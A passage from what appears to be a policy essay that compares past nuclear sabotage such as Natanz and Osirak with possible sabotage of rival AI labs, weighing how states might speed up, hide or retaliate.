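| Sabotage makes a state speed up or hide its programme | Unclear | AI developers may already be going as fast as they can |
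| Nuclear-armed victims respond with restraint | Unclear | No rival has destroyed something they valued this highly |

Iran could respond to the explosion at Natanz within a week because it already had the uranium and centrifuges to enrich to 60% and needed only a political decision to begin. Competing AI companies have less unused capacity. A government could still give them money, approve power stations faster or take control of their work, but these measures would take months to have much effect. Dropping safety checks might be the quickest way to speed up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that competition already weakens safety work, and sabotage would give opponents of that work a new argument. A state that sabotaged a rival because it feared an uncontrollable AI could therefore make that outcome more likely.

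Hiding a large AI project would also be difficult. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that rivals could track its energy use, construction, suppliers and researchers' activity. Iran moved centrifuge work into a mountain, but a big training run needs far more electricity than a centrifuge workshop. A victim might instead divide its training among several ordinary data centres. This would spread the risk and make the project harder to recognise, but it would slow the training somewhat. It would also leave more civilian customers near each possible target.

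Past sabotage is least useful for predicting how a nuclear-armed state would respond to the loss of a leading AI lab. Israel's raid on Osirak and Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers are the nearest comparisons, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons and Russia was already fighting Ukraine. Rendall and colleagues consider the effects of advanced AI on international relations very hard to predict, because those effects depend on both the technology and society's reaction to it. A government might settle for sanctions if it saw AI as one industry among many, but it might treat the same attack as the start of a war if it thought the lab was about to give it a decisive advantage or was its only protection against a rival's AI.
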